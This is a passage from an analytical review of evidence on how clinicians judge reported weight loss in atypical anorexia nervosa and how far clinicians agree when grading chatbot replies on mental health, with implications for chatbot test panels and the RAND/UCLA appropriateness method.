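Real clinicians' judgments are less tidy than those of the nine invented clinicians. The most detailed evidence on how they judge weight loss comes from two papers based on one online survey of people who treat eating disorders. In the first part of the survey, 67 clinicians rated short patient descriptions. In the second, 47 clinicians read the DSM-5 definition of atypical anorexia nervosa and wrote how they would define "significant weight loss".

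### Confidence in a diagnosis as weight loss rises

*Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* used patient descriptions with about as much information as a referral letter. Each described an adult with the behaviour and thoughts of an eating disorder. The patient's end weight (after any loss) was high (BMI 35.9–39.5), normal (20.5–24.3) or borderline low (18.5–18.6).

For each patient, clinicians divided 100 points of confidence among seven answers: anorexia nervosa, atypical anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa, a milder form of bulimia, binge-eating disorder, unspecified eating disorder (the DSM-5 category for illnesses that fit nowhere else) and no eating disorder. The table gives the average confidence in atypical anorexia nervosa.

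| Weight lost | High end weight | Normal end weight | Borderline low end weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| 10% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 38.9% |
| 15% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 46.6% |

No single step in the table looks like a shared cut-off. When patients' end weight was high, confidence rose by 18 points between no loss and a 5% loss, by another 19 between 5% and 10%, and by only 3 after that. The paper describes the relationship as closer to a line than to a jump at one value. This fits the lower half of the range, but above 10%, further weight loss made little difference unless the patient was already thin. Confidence was also well above zero for patients who had lost no weight, although DSM-5 requires significant weight loss for this diagnosis.

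These are averages, and the individual clinicians were far apart. The paper gives a standard error of about 4.3 points for each average at a high-end weight, which for 67 clinicians means a standard deviation of about 35 points. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of only 29, so many clinicians must have answered near one end or the other. For the patient with a high weight and a 10% loss, 40 clinicians at 90% confidence and 27 at 20% would produce almost exactly the published average and standard error. Other combinations would too, but none in which most clinicians answered close to the average of 62%.

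The clinicians also didn't all move in the same direction. When the loss at a high weight went from 10% to 15%, their average confidence rose by 3 points (confidence interval −6 to 12). After allowing for the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, that interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With such a small average rise, some clinicians must have become *less* confident when the patient had lost more weight. Small differences in wording between the descriptions may have caused some of these reversals, and occasion noise may have caused others. The study didn't repeat any cases, so it can't separate the two. Either way, testers shouldn't assume that each member of a real panel has one clean cut-off.

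### Why confidence in a diagnosis is not concern

Using these ratings to label a case concerning when average confidence in atypical anorexia nervosa passes 50% would give the thinnest patients the most reassuring label. At high and normal final weights, the cut-off would lie somewhere between a 5% and a 10% weight loss. At a borderline low final weight, no case would be labeled concerning, even after a 15% loss.

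Confidence in ordinary anorexia nervosa was low for the borderline low patients because the clinicians were dividing their points between two forms of anorexia, both serious. It averaged 23% for patients with no weight loss, 38% at a 5% loss, 45% at 10% and 34% at 15%. The difference in confidence between the two forms was not statistically significant at any of the four levels. The fall from 45% to 34% is odd, since losing more weight should not make anorexia nervosa less likely, and the paper suggests also testing a 20% loss.

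The same problem affects patients at a normal weight, for whom the result depends on which answers count as concern:

| Weight lost, normal end weight | Atypical anorexia only | Either form of anorexia | Either form, or unspecified eating disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 31% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% | 54% | 88% |
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| 15% | 65% | 74% | 89% |

Under the 50% rule, the cut-off is between 5 and 10% in the first column and between 0 and 5% in the second. In the third, every patient counts as concerning, including those who have lost no weight. The third column is probably the most relevant to a chatbot tester, and it hardly changes with weight loss. The clinicians seem to have been fairly sure that these patients had some eating disorder, and the percentage lost mainly affected which disorder they named.

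That isn't surprising, because the descriptions included symptoms. The woman from the first section, with a BMI of 21.1 and a loss of 11.6%, most resembles the patient with a normal end weight and a 10% loss, but she has told the chatbot nothing about how she thinks about food or her body. The study can't show how clinicians would judge her numbers alone. Its participants had also volunteered for a survey about eating disorders and mostly see referred patients, so they had reason to expect illness. A panel from general practice might have different expectations.

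### What clinicians mean by "significant"

When clinicians could answer in their own words, few of them offered a number. Beard and Waller sorted the 47 answers into overlapping categories. Eighteen clinicians wanted a percentage of body weight, but only nine of them said which. One more gave a weekly rate. The answers can be tried on the woman in the example:

| Proposed definition | Clinicians | Does her loss count? |
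|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 6 | Yes |
| 5%, with concerns about body image | 1 | Unknown, since she hasn't mentioned any |
| 10% for young people, 15% for adults | 1 | No |
| 20% | 1 | No |
| More than 2 lb a week, consistently for six weeks | 1 | Unclear, since her average is 1.8 lb but the pace may have varied |

Six of the nine percentages were 10%, which is also about where confidence levelled off in the ratings. This is weak support for treating 10% as the most widely shared figure among eating-disorder clinicians, because those six people are only 13% of the sample of 47. The 37 who gave neither a specific percentage nor a weekly rate may also have had good reasons not to.

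Many of the clinicians thought a percentage was the wrong measure. Thirteen wanted the definition to specify an amount of weight lost over a set time, but didn't say how much or how long, and four wanted it to require rapid loss. Eleven would look for physical effects such as medical instability or malnutrition, and two mentioned menstrual function. Twelve wanted the definition to allow for individual differences, but named different ones, including age, starting weight, growth curves and clinical judgment. Only one thought the existing wording was good enough.

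A test case that gives a percentage of weight lost without saying how long the loss took leaves out information that a large minority of clinicians say they need. A panel may disagree about "I've lost 10% of my weight" even if its members would agree about a 10% loss in six weeks and about a 10% loss in two years. Adding the time period should remove that part of the disagreement. Adding physical signs might remove more, but chatbot users rarely know their blood pressure on standing, so cases that include it would be easier to label but less like real conversations.

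Some of the disagreement concerned the diagnosis itself. Thirteen clinicians questioned whether atypical anorexia nervosa should exist as a separate condition, and seven of them wanted to merge it with anorexia nervosa because they considered a distinction by weight stigmatising. Five worried instead that the definition doesn't separate ill people from well ones. One feared that everyone in a larger body who tries to lose weight would get the diagnosis. On a panel, clinicians from the first group would presumably worry more about missed cases and those from the second about false alarms, and more detail about the woman's weight would not resolve that disagreement.

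### How much a recovered patient should weigh

Clinicians who treat anorexia nervosa in adolescents usually have to commit to a numerical target weight. In *New developments in the diagnosis and treatment of adolescent anorexia nervosa* (2015), Herpertz-Dahlmann, van Elburg and colleagues describe a study in which 18 eating disorder services in nine European countries recommended a target for a 14-year-old girl. The targets ranged from a BMI of 17.5 to 21, and from the 10th to the 75th percentile for her age.

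If the girl were 1.60 m tall, those BMIs would correspond to 45 kg and 54 kg. At 49 kg she would be above the most lenient service's target but nearly 5 kg below the strictest one's. All the respondents were specialist services answering about the same patient, so differences in expertise or in the case can't easily explain a gap this wide.

The original appears to be *The use of target weights in the inpatient treatment of adolescent anorexia* (2006), for which Roots, Hawker and Gowers collected questionnaires and specimen weight charts. They count 21 services, not 18, perhaps because some gave no figure for the girl. They found that services varied considerably in how they calculated a target and how fast they expected patients to gain weight. They thought consensus would be hard to reach because there was so little evidence on outcomes.

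Clinicians' target weights vary partly because their methods differ. Some use a standard point on the population chart, such as the median BMI for the patient's age. Others look at the patient's growth before the illness and aim for the curve she used to follow. The two methods give similar targets for a girl who was always of average weight, but very different ones for a girl who was always heavy. *Intensive Treatments in Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* (Herpertz-Dahlmann, 2021) cites a survey of 103 treatment providers, mostly in the United States, in which about 40% used growth-curve data.

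The published protocols differ too. According to *New understandings meet old treatments*, the manual for family-based treatment, in which parents first take charge of their child's eating, suggests the 50th BMI percentile, while the manual for an enhanced form of cognitive behavioural therapy suggests a BMI of 19 to 20. *Impulsivity and reward and punishment sensitivity among patients* describes an inpatient programme with a target centred on a BMI of 20.5 for patients over 25, minus a pound for each year below that age, down to age 16. In *Factors influencing the length of hospital stay of patients with anorexia nervosa*, a hospital network prefers to use the patient's weight before the illness. If that is unknown, its manual recommends a discharge BMI of at least 16 and ideally 18.5. For an adult of 1.70 m, the figures in these last two sources run from 46 to 59 kg, although a minimum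 for leaving hospital is a less demanding standard than full recovery.

Weight history is a particular problem in atypical anorexia nervosa. For *Stay the course*, Dimitropoulos, Kimber and colleagues (2019) interviewed 23 practitioners of family-based treatment, who disagreed about target weights and about when a patient's weight counts as restored. One described telling families that a child at the 50th percentile was underweight *for her*, and showing them the growth curve to prove it. The 50th percentile is the goal in the treatment manual, and some services in the European study would have set a lower target.

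A clinician's target weight for a patient can be higher than the weight at which they would become concerned. For example, a clinician can want a patient to reach a BMI of 21 and still not be alarmed by a stranger at 19. But both judgments depend on what the clinician considers a healthy weight for that person, so clinicians who disagree by 9 kg about where treatment should end will probably also disagree about whether some reported weights are concerning. The disagreement is probably greatest for adolescents whose past weights are unknown, which includes most teenagers who give a chatbot a single weight.

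### The same symptoms at a higher weight

Several experiments suggest that clinicians are less ready to notice an eating disorder in the heavier of two patients with identical symptoms. A panel looking for eating disorders should be about as ready to notice the illness in both. In a study by Silbiger, which *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* summarises, the written cases described the same behaviour and thoughts at different weights. Clinicians more often identified a restrictive eating disorder (one that involves eating too little) when the patient was below the average weight range.

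Trainees showed a similar pattern in *What's Weight Got to Do With It?*, an experiment that described a client with symptoms of anorexia nervosa as underweight, normal weight or overweight. They were less likely to diagnose anorexia nervosa or its atypical form in the higher-weight client. Their attitudes to treating her were about equally positive at all three weights, so they seem to have missed the illness rather than been reluctant to work with heavier people.

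*Weight bias in mental health settings* (Philip, Standen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that the direction of the bias depends on the symptoms. In general, mental health professionals judged heavier clients to be more disturbed than thinner ones with the same history. But when the symptoms were those of a restrictive eating disorder, they rated heavier clients as less severely ill and recommended less intensive treatment. In one of the reviewed experiments, Kasardo gave 111 college counselling professionals an intake report that differed only in how it described the client's size. The professionals were more likely to recommend weight loss strategies when the report called the client "obese".

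Kons, Essayli and Shook found a similar pattern outside mental health when they surveyed paediatric and family medicine clinicians for *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa*. These clinicians were less likely to consider atypical anorexia nervosa than the typical form, less likely to identify it correctly and less confident in diagnosing it. They were also less likely to refer patients with the atypical form to a specialist or warn them about the risks to their health.

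In a study by Johnson-Munguia and colleagues, cited in the same paper, 64% of care providers diagnosed atypical anorexia nervosa in a patient who had lost no weight but met the other criteria for anorexia nervosa. Strictly under DSM-5, which requires weight loss, this is over-diagnosis. The finding can be consistent with the other results, though it seems to contrast with them, because a provider can ignore the weight-loss requirement when the symptoms are plain and still overlook those symptoms in someone whose size suggests a different problem. It is therefore unsafe to describe clinicians as simply too strict or too lenient about atypical anorexia nervosa.

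A whole panel of clinicians may share the bias, which is a danger for chatbot testing. Suppose a user with a BMI of 37 reports losing 15% of her weight, and all nine clinicians on a panel call the case not concerning. Some of that agreement may come from a habit of regarding weight loss in heavier people as good news. A chatbot that noticed something the panel had missed and flagged the case would then be marked as raising a false alarm. Testers can check for this by including pairs of cases with the same symptoms and percentage of weight lost but different body weights. If the share of clinicians who call the case concerning drops sharply for the heavier person, testers should ask the panel for its medical reasons before accepting the label.

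### Whether the professions disagree

The first section gave reasons to expect dietitians, physicians and eating-disorder specialists to read the same number differently, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* compared therapists with other clinicians and found no significant difference, though the comparison included only one dietitian.

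The test was also narrower than "no effect of profession" suggests. Its degrees of freedom are those of a three-way interaction, which measures whether therapists and others combined weight loss and end weight differently. It would not have detected a difference if therapists had been 10 points more confident about every patient. The paper reports no result for this kind of steady difference in strictness, which would matter most when testers choose a panel.

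The clinicians' age and years of experience did not change how they combined weight loss and end weight either. But two older experiments in Philip and colleagues' review found more weight bias among younger and female professionals. Those experiments concerned general clinical impressions of heavier clients, so they are at most a reason to record panelists' age and gender along with their profession.

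The remaining evidence is mostly one profession's account of another. Some of the practitioners whom Dimitropoulos and colleagues interviewed worried that other health professionals didn't see the weight loss as a problem. One described parents who had followed a doctor's instructions to help their child lose weight and then learned from the eating disorder team that they had to feed the child back up. Freizinger, Recto and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Atypical Anorexia in Youth* that this is because paediatric training covers obesity but, for most providers, not restrictive eating disorders. That is plausible and fits the survey by Kons and colleagues. But the people making these complaints treat eating disorders, so they mainly see the cases that someone else failed to catch. A paediatrician might reply that specialists never meet the many children who lose some weight and are fine.

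None of these studies had dietitians, physicians and eating-disorder specialists rate the same set of numeric cases, and none varied calories, hours of fasting or minutes of exercise. The interviews by Dimitropoulos and colleagues come closest on exercise. One practitioner was more relaxed about activity during treatment when a patient had previously been well above a healthy weight, while another refused to make that exception early in treatment. For calories, Herpertz-Dahlmann and colleagues cite a review of about 400 inpatients in which prescribed intake ranged from 1,000 to more than 1,900 kilocalories a day. Those were different patients at different stages of medical care, so the range doesn't show that two clinicians would disagree about the same patient.

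Testers therefore have no published figure to compare with a panel's votes on fasting, calories or exercise. If seven of nine clinicians call a certain length of fast concerning, nobody can say whether that panel is unusually strict. The weight results can't fill the gap, because a clinician who is relaxed about a 7% loss may be alarmed by a long fast. Testers also can't assume that one profession represents the others. Clinical psychologists made up nearly half of the 67 raters, but a chatbot's miss rate might change if a panel of dietitians, rather than psychologists, supplied the labels. Until someone compares the professions, the safest course is to recruit several people from each and publish their votes separately.

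## How far clinicians agree when they grade chatbot replies

The surveys described so far asked clinicians about patients. Testers also ask clinicians to grade the chatbot's replies, and clinicians who agree about a patient can still disagree about a reply. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman with the 11.6% weight loss her 1,200-kilocalorie meal plan and adds that she has lost weight quickly and might want to see a doctor. Of two clinicians who both find her numbers concerning, one may pass the reply because the chatbot raised the concern, while the other may fail it because the chatbot supplied the plan anyway. Two clinicians who disagree about her numbers may also both approve of a reply in which the chatbot asks how she has been eating before it offers anything.

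Whether clinicians agree on a grade therefore doesn't show whether the case was clear or borderline. Testers who need clinicians both to label the case and to grade the reply should collect the label first, because seeing a calm or alarmed reply may change how a clinician interprets the numbers.

Several teams have measured how far clinicians agree when they grade chatbot replies, and their results differ widely. None designed its test around reported health numbers, and only one gives separate results for eating disorders.

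### Physicians grading one criterion at a time

The largest set of grades comes from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. A physician reads a conversation and a model's reply, then marks whether the reply meets one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs, each consisting of one reply and one of 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

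That figure is hard to interpret because 94.1% of the items had exactly two graders. If every physician had a 13% chance of dissenting on any item, two graders would disagree about 22.5% of the time. They would disagree about as often if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of the items and unanimous on the rest. Only the second situation has a distinct group of contested items, and data with two graders per item can't show which situation is the real one.

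The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and the chance-corrected figure is roughly 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the grades into three parts. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, mainly because replies meet some criteria more often than others. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for the 2.4% mentioned earlier. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, which are inconsistency from case to case and from day to day.

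This overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the individual reply, so when one reply plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference goes into the remainder even if every physician agrees about both. The split rate allows a rough correction. With two graders, the variance within an item averages half the split rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up about 60% of the variation. Hardly any of that disagreement comes from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the split rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

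The study found no sign that grading within one's own specialty made a difference, but the test was weak. HealthBench doesn't release its physicians' specialties, so the study inferred each one from the topics that a language model had assigned to the items the physician graded. The result is not evidence that dietitians, physicians and eating-disorder specialists would grade a reply alike.

The split rate varied more with the criterion's subject. It was lowest, at 19.2%, for criteria on whether a reply expressed suitable uncertainty, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for whether a reply sought more context. A good reply to a worrying number depends largely on those last two, because the chatbot must decide whether to send the person to a doctor and whether to ask a question.

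Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the middling ones. This pattern is partly built into the measure, because they defined a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. When two graders split, the pass rate is 50%, so the reply counts as middling. When they calculated quality without the grade being predicted, it explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. The evidence for agreement is also weaker for bad replies. Replies that nearly all physicians passed had a split rate of 1.9%, but those with a pass rate under one half had a split rate of 38.5%.

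### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

A clinician may be unsure how to judge a conversation for two reasons. *Reducible uncertainty* is doubt that more information about the case would resolve, as when a user gives a weight but no age. *Irreducible uncertainty* is doubt that remains even when the case is fully described, because medicine has no settled answer. In a separate group process, physicians had already tagged some HealthBench conversations with the kind of uncertainty present, so the graders' disagreements did not influence the tags.

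| What the physicians' tags recorded | Items | Split rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds that clinicians disagreed by 2.55 (confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Unsettled medical questions had no detectable effect. A separate set of tags recorded whether the conversation contained enough context. Clinicians disagreed 35.3% of the time when it didn't and 25.8% of the time when it did.

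This is encouraging for testers, who can add missing facts to a case but can't settle a medical question. But only about 500 of the 1,640 splits in the table, a little under a third, would disappear if the items with missing information had split only as often as those with neither problem. Even that estimate assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement, and nobody tested this by adding the information to the same conversations and having physicians grade the replies again. The three groups of items may also differ in which criteria applied to them, and the analysis reports no adjustment for that.

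The comparison is probably narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. The three rates in the table average 19.2%, exactly the split rate for the criteria on expressing uncertainty, so the comparison seems to cover only that topic. This might also explain why physicians split no more often where medicine is unsettled. Physicians who agree that the evidence is unclear can all approve of a reply that acknowledges it. But if they are asked whether a 7% weight loss is concerning, each has to answer yes or no without a fixed medical cut-off. The 13.4% therefore doesn't show that clinicians will agree about *numbers* on which medicine is unsettled.

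### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written which reply, rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

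The table gives the intraclass correlation for each factor and each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
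| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Values below 0.40 conventionally indicate poor agreement. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range only to 0.22 to 0.56. Any two of the psychiatrists gave a reply exactly the same rating 32% to 38% of the time.

The team then interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour and attributed their differences to clinical outlook. Rater A looked first for anything that might hurt the user and was fairly content with a reply that had none. Rater B cared whether the user would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Rater C stressed that a chatbot has no information about a user's culture or circumstances and wanted it to explicitly state its limits. On boundaries, Rater C gave a high rating only if the reply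 included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, and Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are principled positions that no calibration session could reconcile. But the rubric may have caused part of the conflict over boundaries. To earn a 4, a reply must both state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends care but never mentions being an AI meets half of that description, so A and C could each cite the rubric. If the form had asked two yes-or-no questions instead, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed about what the reply contained. They might still have disagreed about whether a chatbot should say it is an AI, but testers could then have seen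 that this was the issue.

Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the replies as more harmful and less adequate than the others did, because C's ratings for harm were the highest. But in the published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means no likelihood of harm. If C used the scale as printed, C was the least worried about harm and the strictest on boundaries and empathy, which is also a coherent position but differs from the one the paper describes.

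The low correlations are also partly due to the replies themselves. Most average ratings lie between 3.5 and 4.5, so the replies may have differed little in quality. A rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 also barely distinguishes between them. Jafari and colleagues report only the absolute-agreement form of the correlation, not the consistency form, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from some raters being consistently stricter than others.

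### The eating-disorder replies

Thirty-six of the 360 replies concerned restrictive eating disorders, where the chatbot risked reinforcing a distorted body image. For these, Jafari and colleagues report only the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the ratings from their centre. It was 0.469 points, the second lowest of ten risk types. Replies about ADHD had the lowest deviation (0.461), and those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) and hallucinations (0.602) had the highest. The average was 0.52.

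For comparison, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 differ from their mean by an average of 0.44. So, roughly, one psychiatrist rated the typical eating-disorder reply a point higher or lower than the other two did.

A small deviation doesn't establish that psychiatrists agree well about eating disorders. The raters may have agreed on which replies were good and which were bad, or they may have given almost every reply a 4. Only the intraclass correlation can distinguish these cases, and the paper doesn't report one for the eating-disorder replies. The team has released the ratings, so anyone could calculate it, but with only 36 replies to nine messages, the estimate would be very imprecise.

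### Clinicians who agreed much more

Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians could apply the VERA-MH rubric consistently. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. The five dimensions they rated included whether the chatbot recognised the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They marked each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

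All three clinicians agreed in 74.7% of the ratings. Of the 1,350 pairs of ratings, 229 differed, so percentage agreement was 83%. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Under the rubric, the worst single fault determines the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ on one question can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. The clinicians disagreed most about guiding users to human care, where 34% of ratings were not unanimous.

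In an earlier trial of the same test, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated conversations after limited training. Pairs of them gave the same rating 43% of the time. Given how often the clinicians used each answer, chance alone would have produced agreement between 33% and 44% of the time, so their agreement was little or no better than chance.

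In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71 to 77% of the time. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so the 77% can't be compared directly with VERA-MH's 0.77. Correcting them would require the share of replies that the experts found undesirable, which the announcement doesn't give. If half were undesirable, the corrected range would be 0.42 to 0.54; if a fifth were, it would be 0.09 to 0.28.

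| Graders | Possible answers | Percentage agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench physicians | 2 | About 78% | About 0.37 (calculated from the split and pass rates) |
| Jafari and colleagues | 5 | 32 to 38% | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21, depending on the factor |
| Belli and colleagues, early VERA-MH trial | 4 | 43% | About 0 to 0.15 (calculated from the answer shares) |
| Bentley and colleagues, later VERA-MH study | 4 | 83% | Alpha 0.77 |
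| OpenAI | 2 | 71 to 77% | Not reported |

HealthBench and the later VERA-MH study differ by only about five points in percentage agreement, but they are far apart after correcting for chance agreement. The VERA-MH clinicians used four answers fairly evenly, so they would have agreed only 28% of the time by chance, compared with 65% for the HealthBench physicians.

### What raised agreement

Between the two VERA-MH trials, the developers replaced a broad rubric with a form of 30 specific items, each tied to an observable fault or omission. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) credit this structure with making the clinicians more consistent. This is plausible, because answering "did the chatbot give a crisis line that is open at all hours?" depends less on a clinician's outlook than answering "how warm was the reply?" But the developers also changed the training, the clinicians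 and the conversations, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the form.

The VERA-MH raters also had more calibration. They trained together, and after every 30 conversations the researchers checked their agreement and gave them feedback. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had one session and then worked alone. All six VERA-MH raters were team leads at one company, and Bentley and colleagues warn that shared procedures and attitudes to risk may have inflated the result. Jafari and colleagues chose not to calibrate for longer because they feared measuring conformity instead of independent judgement. Both concerns are reasonable. A tester who wants a repeatable score will want raters who apply the same rules, but their agreement doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would accept those rules.

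Agreement also depends on which cases clinicians grade. The VERA-MH conversations ranged from users with no suicide risk to users in immediate danger, and some of the replies came from GPT-4o, an older model. Clinicians agreed most about GPT-4o, though the difference could be chance, and practice sessions had suggested that longer, more complex replies were harder to grade consistently. The gap was larger for a language model that applied the same rubric. Its agreement with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. Agreement is therefore likely to fall as chatbots stop making obvious mistakes, because the remaining failures are subtler. OpenAI selected difficult conversations, which probably lowered its figure.

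### Missing information or incompatible outlooks

Borgohain and Mariathas consider missing information the best-supported cause of disagreement, while Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to incompatible outlooks. Each study also contains some evidence for the other explanation.

In HealthBench, physicians' steady strictness explains only 2.4% of the variation. Their outlooks could still matter, because an outlook needn't make someone strict about everything. Rater C, for example, was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm. Differences like these largely cancel out in an overall average and would appear instead as physicians differing over *particular criteria*. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, or about 8% of the total. Together with steady strictness, that is roughly a sixth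 of all the disagreement. The data can't show whether the physicians read those criteria differently or cared about different things.

In their interviews, the psychiatrists clearly described the problem of missing information. Rater B said that grading requires imagining who will receive the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Rater A also named age, stage of development and support at home as things that matter but that a rater can't see. A user who describes a problem indirectly gives the rater less to go on, so if missing information were the main cause of disagreement, the psychiatrists should have disagreed more about replies to indirect messages. The study's data could be used to test this, because Jafari and colleagues deliberately varied directness, but they report disagreement only by condition, severity and model, not by directness.

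With three raters, the study also can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of the person who holds it. The psychiatrists were asked to explain their ratings in interviews afterward, and people can usually give a reason whether or not it influenced them at the time. The interviews are better evidence on boundaries, where C's stated rule matches 332 nearly identical scores, than on factors such as correctness, where the averages of B and C differ by 0.01.

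The high agreement in VERA-MH shows that clinicians can set their own standards aside when a form defines what counts as a fault. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the disagreement may only have moved to an earlier stage, when the developers decided what to put on the form.

Both causes probably contribute to disagreement, but on different parts of the task. In the woman's case, adding her age and history would help two clinicians agree if they had pictured different people, but not if they disagreed about whether a chatbot should write a diet plan for someone it has just advised to see a doctor.

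A third possible source of disagreement is occasion noise, where the same person grades the same reply differently at different times. Neither team could measure it because nobody in either study graded the same reply twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding between benign and cancerous, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency might make up 20 to 40% of their unexplained remainder. If grading chatbot replies is similarly inconsistent, a fair number of the splits in HealthBench would have come out differently had the same two physicians graded on another day.

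## Whether disagreement should define the borderline band

When the invented panel votes five to four that a 7% weight loss is concerning, one clinician's opinion decides whether a chatbot that ignores the loss has made a mistake. Testers can avoid this by putting the case in a *borderline band*, the set of cases they treat as having no single correct label. They then need a rule for which cases go in the band, and that rule affects the chatbot's error rates because it determines which cases are left out of the test.

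Testers could include in the borderline band cases where the panel disagrees, cases where published cut-offs conflict, or cases where the evidence on outcomes favours neither raising a concern nor leaving the person alone.

### What each rule needs

A rule based on the panel's votes needs enough clinicians who answer independently. It works for any reported number, including hours of fasting, for which the official documents give no cut-off. But votes only record opinion, so the rule fails when clinicians lack a fact about the case or share a mistaken belief.

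A rule based on published cut-offs is easy to apply and repeat, but the result depends on which publications count. With the 5% and 10% figures, the band for weight loss runs from 5 to 10%. *Psychopathological and Organic Features of Atypical Anorexia Nervosa in Developmental Age* lists definitions of significant weight loss that use 5%, 10%, 15%, 18–20%, 25%, 1.3 BMI points and no loss at all. If they all count, the band covers almost every case a tester would write. The 1.3-point definition also has no single percentage equivalent, since it is 5.4% for someone who starts at a BMI of 23.9, like the woman in the first section, and 3.4% for someone who starts at 38. Fasting has no published cut-offs, so this rule gives no band for it.

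A rule based on outcomes comes closest to what matters for the user. Suppose testers decide that missing an ill person is nine times as bad as flagging a well one. A flag is then worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If studies put the chance for some case between 15 and 30%, the chatbot should flag it. If they put it between 5 and 20%, the range includes the 10% threshold, so the evidence doesn't favour either choice and the case belongs in the band. To use this rule, testers need to know how likely illness is at each number, how much a flag helps an ill person and how much it harms a well one. Research on small weight losses gives some information about the likelihood of illness, but none about the benefit or harm of a flag.

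### The RAND/UCLA precedent

Medicine has long had a method for sorting cases by expert opinion without requiring the experts to agree. In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures on patients who didn't need them or failed to perform them on patients who did. Clinical trials rarely covered patients in enough detail to show who needed a procedure, so the researchers combined the available evidence with the judgment of an expert panel.

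*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method's steps. The organisers review the research and write a list of patient descriptions, which in past studies has ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000. Each expert first rates every description alone, from 1, where the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. The experts then meet for a day or two, see one another's ratings, discuss the differences and rate the whole list again individually.

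The final ratings put each description into one of three classes:

- Appropriate: a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- Uncertain: a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- Inappropriate: a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

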